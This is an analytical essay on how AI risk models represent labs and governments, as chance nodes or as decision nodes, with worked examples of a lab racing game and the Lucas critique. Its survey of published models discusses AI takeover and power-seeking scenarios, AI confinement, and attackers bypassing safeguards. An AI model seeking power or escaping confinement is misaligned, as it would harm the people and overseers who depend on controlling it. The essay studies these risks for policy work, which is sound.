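# Treating AI developers and governments as chance nodes in risk models

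## Chance nodes, decision nodes and the question at issue

Risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now apply it to the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a system in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the estimated risk with a limit they have already set. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks.

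In a reactor model, a typical step is a physical event, such as a pump starting. Many steps in a model of AI risk are choices, such as whether a government passes a law or whether two labs race, each cutting its safety work to release a system before the other. A modeller can assign a probability to a choice, just as for the pump. The choice is then a *chance node*, a variable whose value depends on a probability, which may in turn depend on other variables. The modeller can instead use a *decision node*, a variable whose value an actor in the model chooses, given what that actor knows and wants. The question is when representing a choice as a chance node distorts the model's results.

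### One risk in four diagrams

An example model has three variables: whether a government passes a binding law on AI safety, whether the labs race, and whether a catastrophe follows. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

An *event tree* is a diagram that follows an initial event through later events, with a probability on each branch. Suppose the initial event is the announcement of an AI system far more capable than any before it. The tree splits first on whether a law passes (40% yes), then on whether developers race (30% if the law passes, 70% if it does not), and finally on whether a catastrophe occurs. This gives eight paths, four of which end in catastrophe.

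| Law passes? | Labs race? | Probability of reaching this point | Probability of catastrophe from here | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.0072 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.0420 |
| No | No | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0036 |

The products add up to 0.0556, so the model puts the risk of catastrophe at a little under 6%.

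A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction, starting from the unwanted outcome and breaking it into combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. Here the catastrophe happens if racing labs release a dangerous system OR careful labs release one by mistake. For racing labs to release one, the labs must race AND their hurried tests must miss the danger. "The labs race" sits under the AND gate where a reactor engineer would put a stuck valve. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Event trees for power plants already include what the operators do as well as what the equipment does.

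The event tree has to repeat "labs race?" on every branch, but a *Bayesian network* shows each variable once. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. In the example, arrows run from the law to racing, from the law to catastrophe, and from racing to catastrophe. Each variable has a *conditional probability table*, which lists its probability for every combination of values of its direct causes. The table for racing has two rows, 0.3 with the law and 0.7 without. The table for catastrophe has four rows. The law has no cause in the diagram, so it needs only one figure, 0.4.

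These tables fix the whole model through the product rule, which Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, write in this form:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of xᵢ. The joint probability is the probability that all the variables take the given values. It equals the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For a law, a race and a catastrophe, the joint probability is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.0072, as in the top row of the table.

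A network with three variables and every possible arrow needs seven numbers, as many as the full joint distribution. Leaving out arrows reduces how many numbers are needed, but each omission is a claim about the world. If a network has no arrow from the law to racing, and no indirect route between them, it implies that labs race with the same probability whatever the government does.

Pearl and Russell also distinguish observing a variable from setting it. In their example, the season affects whether a garden sprinkler is on. Someone who sees that it is on can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season. To work out the effect of an action, the modeller sets the variable to the chosen value, deletes the arrows into it and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged. Similarly, if a frightening accident makes a law more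 likely, news that the law has passed is evidence of an accident, but legislators should not treat their own votes as evidence of one.

The instruction to leave the other tables alone rests on the assumption that the mechanisms they describe are stable. That assumption is safe for rain and pavements, but less safe when a table summarises how a group of companies will behave.

### What a decision node lacks

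An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with added decision nodes and a node for what the decision-maker values. In *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy trace the first use to 1973, when analysts at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the American Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency wanted to know whether to put more intelligence resources there.

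A decision node has no conditional probability table. In the textbook section *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, Poole and Mackworth describe a delivery robot that can take a short route, with a 20% chance of an accident, or a long one, with a 1% chance. It can also wear protective pads or go without. The modeller supplies the accident probabilities and a score from 0 to 100 for each outcome, but no probability that the robot takes the short route. The calculation selects the short route with pads, which has the highest expected score, 83. The short route without pads scores 80.6, and the long route scores less with or without pads.

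A legislature can work through the AI example in the same way. If it passes the law, the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 2.5%. If it does not, the probability is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 7.6%. If the legislature counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points and the law's burden on industry as a loss of 3, the expected loss is 5.5 points with the law and 7.6 without, so it should pass the law. If it counts the burden as a loss of 6, the expected loss with the law rises to 8.5 and it should vote the law down. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because the legislature gives the burden more weight. Neither calculation uses the 40% chance that the law passes.

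Bielza and colleagues explain that an arrow into a decision node shows what the actor knows when choosing. If a safety report comes out before the vote, an arrow runs from the report to the law, and the solution is a rule such as "pass the law if the report is bad". Everitt and colleagues, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), call such a rule a policy and write it as a set of conditional probabilities for the decision given the information. Once the modeller adds a policy, the diagram again has a full joint distribution, like any Bayesian network.

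A risk model can properly assign probabilities to a choice, but their source matters. At a decision node, they follow from the actor's aims and information and can change when either does, whereas at a chance node someone enters them in advance and they stay the same until someone edits the table.

### Whose decision it is

The *client* is the decision-maker whom a modeller means to advise. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), which sets out a model named ASI-PATH, comes close to this idea when it describes decision variables as the ones that people settle with the model's help. Whether an act is a decision node or a chance node therefore depends on the client. A legislature can choose whether to pass a new AI law but is uncertain whether labs will race. A lab working out its release schedule chooses whether to race, and treats the law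 as uncertain. An insurer who only wants to set a premium controls neither, so both are chance nodes and the 5.56% is the number the insurer needs.

The meaning of the arrows also depends on the client. In the legislature's diagram, the arrow from the law to racing means that the law alters the probability of a race, whereas in the lab's diagram it means that the lab will know the result of the vote before deciding whether to race. If the lab has to decide before the vote, the arrow must be removed from its diagram.

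A node can change type within a single analysis. In the cybersecurity example in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), a defender acts, an attacker responds, and the defender acts again. The analysis first treats the defender's last move as the decision node and everything else as chance nodes. It then enters the solution in that node's table and makes the attacker's move the decision node, so both of the defender's moves are chance nodes at this stage. Finally, it solves for the defender's first move.

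The order of solving matters there because the attacker is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% risk from cobras. The rocks and cobras can properly be modelled as chance nodes, and the traveller should take the safe bridge. If the traveller is instead a fugitive with an armed pursuer on the far bank, the safe bridge is the obvious place for the pursuer to wait. That gives the fugitive a reason to avoid it, but the pursuer can follow the same reasoning.

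In game theory, the study of choices that depend on one another in this way, an actor's *best response* is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. If the pursuer waits at the safe bridge, the fugitive's best response is to risk the rocks, with a 90% chance of survival. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each actor's choice is a best response to the others'. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* gives the example of airlines that pass luggage to one another. An airline that screens its own bags may still load an unscreened bag from a partner, so how much it gains from paying for security depends on what it expects the others to pay. With two airlines, there can be one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does, even though both would be better off if both invested.

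If a modeller gives each airline an independent 50% chance of investing, exactly one airline will invest in half of the model's runs, even though that outcome is not an equilibrium.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

The objection that a model treats people's choices as random events can mean any of three things. Each has a different remedy, and one can apply to a model without the others. Later sections test all three.

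One complaint is that the model gives a probability to the client's own choice. The figure of 5.56% is an average over the legislature's two options, weighted by a guess about how it will vote, and neither option has that risk. Suppose the tolerable limit is 5%. The average exceeds it, but the risk is half the limit with the law in force and well above the limit without it. A legislature that saw only the average would not learn that passing the law would bring the risk below the limit. The modeller can easily fix this by turning the node into a decision node or reporting a separate risk for each option. The complaint does not apply when the same figure is given to an insurer, because the insurer does not choose how the legislature votes.

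A different complaint is that the model leaves out how other actors respond to policy. An arrow from the law to racing partly addresses this, but the racing table has a single row for "the law passes", and whoever filled in that row had a particular law in mind. A stricter law might push labs to move abroad, and a law with a long delay might set off a rush to release systems before it takes effect. The labs also respond to one another, and the government to the labs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models are snapshots that set a likely attack against an assumed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt. They also point out that a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback because it has no loops. The dispute over American models of bioterrorism, which treated terrorists' decisions as random events, was largely about this complaint. It is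 much harder to remedy, because a modeller who wants to predict responses to an untried policy needs some account of what the other actors want.

The remaining complaint is that the model may produce a *reflexive estimate*, one whose publication changes the probability of what it estimates. Labs and legislators, unlike rocks and cobras, can read the estimate and react to it. In the example, the overall probability of racing is 54%. A lab that sees this figure may conclude that its rivals will probably cut corners and decide to cut its own first. Legislators who see the 5.56% may be alarmed and pass the law, in which case the 40% was too low. The problem depends on who reads the number, so the same model in a private memorandum to one client, who keeps it secret, would not change the labs' expectations. A good account of how labs respond to laws does not solve the problem, because it can be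 right in every row and still omit what the labs do after reading the estimate.

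## How published AI risk models represent labs and governments

Published models of catastrophic AI risk cover threats ranging from runaway superintelligence to phishing emails. Labs and governments play a large part in the older models, which contain few numbers. The newer models contain many numbers, but they mostly represent criminals and spies, and labs and governments are peripheral or absent.

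### Superintelligence models, 2017 to 2023

ASI-PATH, the model that Barrett and Baum published in 2017, is a fault tree for a catastrophe in which humans build a "seed" AI, it improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and it uses that advantage to cause a global disaster such as human extinction. The model adds five decision nodes to the tree: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and enforcement by other AIs. Every other event is a random variable, or chance node.

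No single actor makes all five of these decisions. Barrett and Baum list governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers as possible decision-makers. A government's review board might be able to forbid a project, while a funder's board could only withhold money, but the diagram has one node for both. Solving an influence diagram requires one decision-maker's values and information, so as it stands ASI-PATH is a list of possible interventions, and a client would have to specify which of them it can carry out.

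Barrett and Baum's tree mostly represents what developers do as chance events. In one branch, a superintelligence is created with no containment. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might lack the means to contain it, might believe that containment would fail, or might want the AI to gain the upper hand. A lack of means is a technical limit, but a belief and a goal are what a modeller needs for a decision node. The distinction between chance and decision nodes is also hard to defend here. The model treats whether developers use any containment as a random variable, but "AI confinement" as a decision node. Yet confinement consists of restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, which only its developers can add.

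Barrett and Baum discuss how developers might respond to policy. A secret project could avoid review by a board, a board in one country may have no power over research in another, and a race between projects could be a reason to launch early. Their diagram can represent these responses only by making an arrow weaker or stronger. Encouragement of safety research alone has 30 arrows, because it may work better against some failures than others. The published model contains no probabilities, so nobody has had to estimate how strong the arrows are.

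The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI does have numbers. It uses a chain of six premises:

1. It becomes feasible, by 2070, to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and match or outdo people at important tasks.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy.
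4. Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage.
5. The damage grows into a takeover.
6. The takeover is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise has a probability conditional on the ones before it, and the product is about 5%.

The middle premises of this chain depend on the choices of labs and governments. The second premise is about what developers want, and the third is partly about what they will agree to release. Participants in a later workshop on the argument wanted to split the third premise in two, separating how hard it is to build a safe system from how likely someone is to build an unsafe one. They also wanted the model to show that a lab's ability to detect misalignment affects its decision to deploy. They found the fourth premise hard to estimate because they had to average over scenarios where safe AI systems already help with defence, where an early accident has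 provoked a strong response, and where the dangerous system arrives too fast for anyone to respond. The resulting estimate includes a forecast of government behaviour, but the model has no separate input that a government could change to see how much its own response would help.

A policy may also affect several premises at once. Suppose a law on deployment cut the second, third and fourth probabilities by a fifth each. The total would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. A reader who assumed the law affected only the third premise would get 4%. A chain of premises allows the fuller calculation, but it has no variable for the law, so the reader has to know which probabilities the law would change.

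*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map, which its builders began publishing in 2021. It grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The map links hypotheses about how advanced AI might arrive, which safety research might succeed and how control might fail. It was built in software that can attach a probability to each hypothesis.

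The takeover part of the map covers whether the leading "project" gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. A project may be a team in a company, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue group. One condition is that "governing systems", which include governments, institutions, laws, norms and even rival AI projects, fail to prevent the takeover. Another is that the project chooses to pursue dominance, either because the AI itself seeks influence or because it obeys its makers and they direct it to take over. The map therefore represents both the choice to seek world domination and the attempt to stop it as probabilities.

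These two probabilities are unlikely to be independent. A government that sees a lab nearing dominance has a strong reason to step in, and a lab that expects this has a reason to hide its progress or speed up. An expert who estimates the probabilities can account for this reasoning, but must do so in their head.

The map's builders also proposed to estimate the leading project's head start from the usual lead times of large engineering projects, and from how much of its lead the project would keep once AI progress sped up. Unlike an AI project, a dam project has no competitors that might work faster if they learned they were behind. The map also includes competition as an outcome, in a scenario where AI systems do what their owners want but rivalry between the owners destroys most of what people value. In the map, this scenario is possible only if no project achieves dominance, and the destructive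 force of competition is a hypothesis that is either true or false. The builders acknowledged that this part of the map was more binary than they thought justified.

In 2023 the project put Carlsmith's six premises into Analytica, a program that displays every model as an influence diagram. Users can set six sliders or load the estimates of the experts who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Those estimates varied enormously, with a median of about 9%. Several premises combine claims about the technology with claims about how labs and governments will behave, so readers cannot tell from the spread which of these the experts disagree about. Influence diagrams can include decision nodes, but the project entered the premises as probabilities. A user may think of moving the "incentives" slider as passing a law, but the model does not specify which law would move it or how far.

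The builders considered how people respond to danger and warned of "sleepwalk bias", the habit of predicting that others will let a disaster happen when they would in fact act to prevent it. Warnings usually take the form "this will happen unless someone acts", and a modeller who copies one as a prediction leaves out the condition. The Analytica version lets users allow for this bias, along with other broad doubts about forecasts of doom, by entering a separate estimate and a weight. This correction is sensible for someone who wants a single overall number, but it is of little use to a government comparing policies because it changes the total without linking the change to anything the government might do.

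Assumptions about behaviour can also shape a model's structure. Carlsmith's chain requires six things to happen before a catastrophe. Other researchers, such as Nate Soares, instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The Analytica builders linked this disagreement partly to how people expect society to respond. Someone who thinks that institutions follow their internal incentives along a fixed path will see disaster as the default, but anyone who sees many ways for people to react will not want to make survival depend on a particular list of conditions.

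The economist Tyler Cowen complained that two decades of debate had produced no mathematical model of how AI would end the world. A commenter in the online discussion of the Analytica version replied that nobody has a mathematical model of whether China and the United States will go to war over Taiwan, or whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon. Analysts use judgment for those questions, running wargames and asking experts, and the commenter thought the political steps in an AI model should be handled the same way.

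This is a good argument for using expert judgment, but a weaker one for using chance nodes. In a wargame, the players see one another's moves and respond, so the game can show that a blockade led to one reaction and a warning to another. A modeller who reduces the game to a 20% chance of war loses that information. Entering a separate probability of war for each policy would keep some of it.

### Cyber models, 2025 and 2026

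Cybercrime has records of past attacks, which superintelligence does not. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use such records to build nine models, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The largest group of authors comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model is a Bayesian network that multiplies four factors:

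expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The starting node is an AI system's performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The modellers use Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Experts estimate each factor for AI systems that can solve progressively harder tasks. A simulation then draws repeatedly from their estimates to produce a range for the total.

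In this structure, the decisions to become a cybercriminal and to attack again are uncertain quantities that depend on AI capability. An expert who estimates how many groups will attack small firms once AI reaches a given level must assume something about policing, ransom payments and the firms' defences. The experts write down their reasons, but the network has no variables for these factors.

Such behavioural quantities were also among the hardest to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts worked through one of the models, on ransomware attacks against small firms. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that a step in the attack would succeed. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Murray and colleagues used a language model in place of experts for the other eight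 models. On the ransomware model, where the two could be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower.

The models treat the choice of target similarly. There are two pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differ mainly in whether the victim is large or small, so that the modellers can see whether AI helps criminals move up to bigger targets. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers targeting small firms rises as AI improves, while the number targeting large firms changes little. But each scenario has its own estimate of the number of attackers, so the calculation would not shift attackers to other targets if small firms improved their security.

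Labs are almost absent from the models by Murray and colleagues, who assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a system whose weights are public. This is reasonable for a worst case, but it makes the models less useful to AI companies, which the team hopes will use them to decide what to develop and deploy. A company can compare the estimated harm at different levels of capability, but it can't compare releasing a system with strong safeguards, releasing it with weak ones and keeping it in-house, because the models give attackers complete access in all three cases.

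The models include defenders but hold their defences fixed. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the harm rises to $360 million. If firms respond with better defences that bring the success rate back to 5%, the harm falls to $225 million. If 50 groups then quit because fewer attempts succeed, it falls to about $188 million. A model with fixed defences would produce only the $360 million estimate.

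Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also note that attackers, defenders and police constantly adapt to one another. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, largely switched from encrypting its victims' files to just stealing them. They reasonably argue for publishing numbers anyway, because a specific figure, unlike a verbal description of the risk, lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

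*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) represents defences more explicitly. It proposes replacing phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which labs use to say when an AI system becomes too dangerous, with probabilities of crossing a defined threshold. In its phishing example, one node represents the increase in the volume of phishing attacks due to AI and has four possible states. The probabilities of those states may depend on the availability of AI tools with offensive capabilities and on how well current methods detect phishing. The published network is a sketch and lacks a full set of probabilities.

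The availability of AI tools depends largely on labs' decisions about what to release and how tightly to guard it. The sketch represents availability as a chance node, which suits a regulator or a bank. But its authors also hope that developers will use such networks before deploying a system. For a developer, the availability of its own system is a decision, and only the availability of its rivals' systems is uncertain.

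In the proposed "what-if" analysis, a user enters a hypothetical state for a node and reads off the effect on the threshold. This can mislead because observing a variable is different from setting it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to improve its detection and enters "detection is very good" as an observation. The program may infer that heavy attacks have prompted more investment, which is the wrong inference for that decision.

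Past data can fill in some of the tables. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. A trend like this already includes how attackers responded to the defences and policing of those years. It is therefore a good guide to next year if defences and policing stay roughly the same, but is less reliable for predicting the effects of a new policy.

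### The models compared

| Model | Choices that appear | How they enter | What they depend on | Client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASI-PATH, by Barrett and Baum | Review boards, safety research, confinement; developers' use of containment | Interventions as decision nodes; developers' acts as chance nodes | Developers' acts depend on the interventions; no probabilities given | Governments, companies, funders, researchers and others |
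| Carlsmith's six premises | Building and deploying risky systems; society's response to damage | Inside the probabilities of broader premises | The premises before them | Anyone judging the overall risk |
| The map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | Governing systems stop a project; a project pursues dominance | Hypotheses that can take probabilities | For pursuing dominance: the AI's goals and its makers' orders | No single client; exploration, planning and decision support |
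| Analytica version of Carlsmith's premises | As in Carlsmith | Sliders, with a separate adjustment for general doubts | The premises before them | Anyone judging the overall risk |
| Nine cyber models by Murray and colleagues | Number of attackers and attempts; labs' safeguards; defenders' reactions | Attackers as uncertain quantities; safeguards assumed to fail; reactions left out | AI benchmark performance | Security teams, evaluators, AI companies, policymakers |
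| Phishing network by Jackson and colleagues | Volume of attacks; availability of AI tools; countermeasures | Chance nodes | For volume: AI tools and detection methods | AI developers, evaluators, oversight bodies |

### The modellers' reasons

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build such models. They found that most current models are snapshots, which describes the two cyber projects well. They distinguish two kinds of change that a snapshot misses. Within one attack, which may last weeks, the intruder and the defender keep reacting to each other. Over months, both sides also change their usual methods, so a single attack may not represent even a year of attacks.

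Modellers most often cite a shortage of data as their reason for using chance nodes rather than decision nodes. Criminals do not publish their staff numbers or failed attempts, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add, in their work on thresholds, that industry reports may exaggerate a threat such as phishing because their publishers sell protection against it. These problems are real, but they also affect chance nodes, since the number of attackers is badly documented too. A decision node would need evidence about what attackers want and know, which may be just as scarce. The shortage of data is therefore a reason for wide error bars under either method, not a reason to prefer one of them.

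The number of parameters is a stronger reason. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most modellers assume there are no correlations, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Adding responses makes the problem worse. Take the two variables from the earlier example, whether a law is in force and whether labs race. A snapshot needs three numbers, one for the probability of the law and two for the probability of racing with and without it. If the modeller instead follows both variables for five years and lets each depend on both of their values in the year before, each variable needs four numbers for every year after the first. The four later years add 32 numbers, for a total of 35. The modeller can cut this to 11 by using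 the same tables for every later year, but that assumes labs will respond to a law in the fifth year just as they did in the second.

This example also shows how to represent feedback despite the ban on loops in Bayesian networks. An arrow can run from racing in 2027 to the law in 2028, and from there to racing in 2029. According to the workshop report, such time-indexed nodes are technically feasible but add parameters and uncertainty. The ban therefore explains why a snapshot has no feedback, but it does not explain the shortage of decision nodes, since influence diagrams also ban loops and ASI-PATH includes five decision nodes.

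Another option in the workshop report is a defender response function, a rule that gives the level of defence for each level of attack. In the phishing case, the rule might have companies double their spending on filters when attacks double. This would improve on fixed defences. But the modeller writes the rule in advance, so it will be wrong if a new law or a cheaper filter changes what companies find worthwhile.

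Murray and colleagues have a more specific reason for leaving out defenders' reactions, which is that they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If they are right, leaving those reactions out may be a fair approximation until defenders catch up. It is less convincing at the high end of their models, where they estimate the harm from AI systems that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench. When they ran the simulations in October 2025, the best systems they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so defenders would have at least some time to prepare before systems could solve every task.

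The simplest alternative is to keep using snapshots but update them often. The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack, should trigger an update. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. Frequent updates would help a client monitor the current level of risk, but they would be less help in choosing between untried policies, because responses to a policy only show up in the data after it has been chosen.

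The participants also expected the field to need several models, and saw this as an advantage. Two models might produce very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same measure above another. The workshop report treats such agreement as a good sign, which it is if the models do not share the same flaw. If every model holds attackers' behaviour fixed, all of them may rank highly a measure that attackers would quickly learn to evade.

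Agent-based modelling, which the workshop report also mentions, replaces the single diagram with a simulation of many actors who follow their own rules and affect one another. It can include feedback without special devices. The modeller still has to choose the actors' rules, whereas in game models of AI races, the actors' choices follow from their aims.

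## A worked example: how a fixed probability of racing can mislead

Suppose two labs are competing to build the same AI system. Each chooses to be Careful or Fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below, like those in the earlier example, are illustrative and are not estimates of how real labs behave.

The winner's prize is worth 100 points. If both labs work at the same speed, each wins with probability 0.5. A Fast lab with a Careful rival wins with probability 0.8. The winner then releases its system, which causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3 if the winner was Fast and 0.05 if it was Careful. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each lab also loses 50 points, whichever lab caused it.

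A lab's expected payoff is its chance of winning without a catastrophe times the 100-point prize, minus the probability of a catastrophe times the 50-point loss. When both labs are Careful, each gets 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 45. When only one lab is Fast, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the Fast lab gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.25 × 50 = 43.5 and the Careful lab gets 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.25 × 50 = 6.5. When both are Fast, each gets 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 20.

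Now suppose a new safety tool halves the danger of fast work, from 0.3 to 0.15, and leaves the danger of careful work unchanged. The same arithmetic gives the right half of the table.

| Choices | Payoffs without the tool | Risk of catastrophe | Payoffs with the tool | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Careful | 45 each | 5% | 45 each | 5% |
| One Fast, one Careful | Fast 43.5, Careful 6.5 | 25% | Fast 61.5, Careful 12.5 | 13% |
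| Both Fast | 20 each | 30% | 35 each | 15% |

Without the tool, a lab with a Careful rival does slightly better by being Careful too (45 against 43.5), and a lab with a Fast rival does much better by being Fast (20 against 6.5). It is therefore an equilibrium for both labs to be Careful, and also for both to be Fast.

### What the fixed probability hides

A modeller advising a government on whether to fund the tool might treat racing (both labs being Fast) as a chance node, with a 20% probability of racing and an 80% probability that both labs are Careful. Without the tool, the risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. To assess the tool, the modeller replaces 0.3 with 0.15 and leaves everything else unchanged. The risk falls to 7%, so the tool looks like a good investment.

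But the tool also changes the labs' incentives. A lab with a Careful rival now gets 61.5 by being Fast and 45 by being Careful. With a Fast rival, it gets 35 by being Fast and 12.5 by being Careful. Fast is the best response in either case, so both-Fast is the only equilibrium and the risk is 15%. The risk therefore rises by five percentage points instead of falling by three, as the government expected.

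A much weaker tool would have the same effect on the labs. If *h* is the probability that a Fast winner causes a catastrophe, a lone Fast lab gets 79.5 − 120*h*, which exceeds 45 once *h* falls below 0.2875. A tool that cut *h* only from 0.3 to 0.28 would therefore make racing the only equilibrium, with a risk of 28%. The model with a fixed probability would instead show the risk falling slightly, to 9.6%. The tool would have to cut *h* below 0.1 for the risk to end up below the original 10%.

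If *h* is above a second threshold, 0.525, a lab does better to be Careful even when its rival is Fast, so the only equilibrium is for both to be Careful. Racing is therefore the only equilibrium when danger is low, restraint is the only one when danger is high, and either can occur in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a richer model of two firms that can change speed at any time.

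If the labs would otherwise have been Careful, the tool hurts them too, since each gets 35 instead of 45. Both would prefer an agreement to stay Careful, but either could gain 16.5 points by breaking it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general form of this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to how economists used large statistical models of the economy. These models used coefficients estimated from past data to predict how much households spend, how much firms invest and so on. To evaluate a policy, economists would change the policy variable and keep the coefficients. Lucas pointed out that the coefficients summarise choices people made under the old policy, and that people who understand a new policy will choose differently.

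One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method treated any change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would increase the amount of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he thought a model with more realistic delays would give a somewhat smaller ratio. The standard method gets the direction of that effect right, whereas the fixed probability in the two-lab example gets the direction wrong.

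Lucas considered the models good at short-term forecasting, where his objection seldom matters, and thought the objection fundamental only when someone compares policies. The same distinction applies to AI risk. An insurer who needs to set a premium before the tool exists can use the 10% figure if there is good evidence for the 20% it is based on, but a government deciding whether to fund the tool cannot rely on the difference between 10% and 7%.

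The logic of the critique does not establish how much behaviour shifts in practice. Keynesian economists tested for such shifts and questioned whether they could explain why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s.

Lucas also proposed a repair, making the coefficients depend on the policy. He thought economists could estimate that dependence from past data when a policy follows a rule that people understand, but not when it comes as a series of surprises. The dependence would be hard to estimate for a new kind of safety tool, because there may be no earlier tool whose effects on labs a modeller could study.

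### A missing arrow or the wrong type of node

In a Bayesian network, Lucas's repair is to add an arrow from the tool to racing. The table for racing then gives a probability of 0.2 without the tool and 1 with it. The risk with the tool is 1 × 0.15, or 15%, the same as in the game. Racing is still a chance node. The 7% figure was wrong because the arrow was missing, and a modeller can correct it without using any game theory in the network itself.

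The 1 in the second row is a problem because it came from solving the game. Suppose engineers find that the tool is much less effective than they thought, cutting the danger of fast work only to 0.29. The modeller corrects the catastrophe table but leaves the probability of racing at 1, so the network gives a risk of 29%. But at 0.29 a lone Fast lab gets 44.7, less than the 45 it would get by staying Careful, so both-Careful is an equilibrium again. If the modeller still thinks there is a 20% chance of racing when both equilibria are possible, the risk is 9.8%.

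The arrow was in the right place this time, but racing should have been a decision node instead of a chance node. Its probabilities ought to change when the modeller changes the danger of fast work, the size of the prize, or the loss from a catastrophe.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to tell the two types apart. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its main example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse learned that the cheese was usually on the left instead, it would change direction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe got wider.

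A risk modeller can test whether a fixed probability suits a lab's choice by changing another number in the model, such as the danger of fast work, and asking whether the lab would choose differently if it knew about the change. If so, the choice belongs in a decision node, or in a chance node whose probability the modeller recalculates whenever that number changes. If the lab has committed to a release date regardless of the danger, a chance node with a fixed probability represents its choice well.

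A lab can respond to the tool only if it knows about it before choosing whether to race. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changes made before the actors settle on their strategies, to which they can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which they cannot. If someone secretly added the tool to the winner's system after both labs had chosen, the 7% figure would be correct. Holding the probability of racing fixed therefore gives the effect of a secret tool, but the government was asking about a public one.

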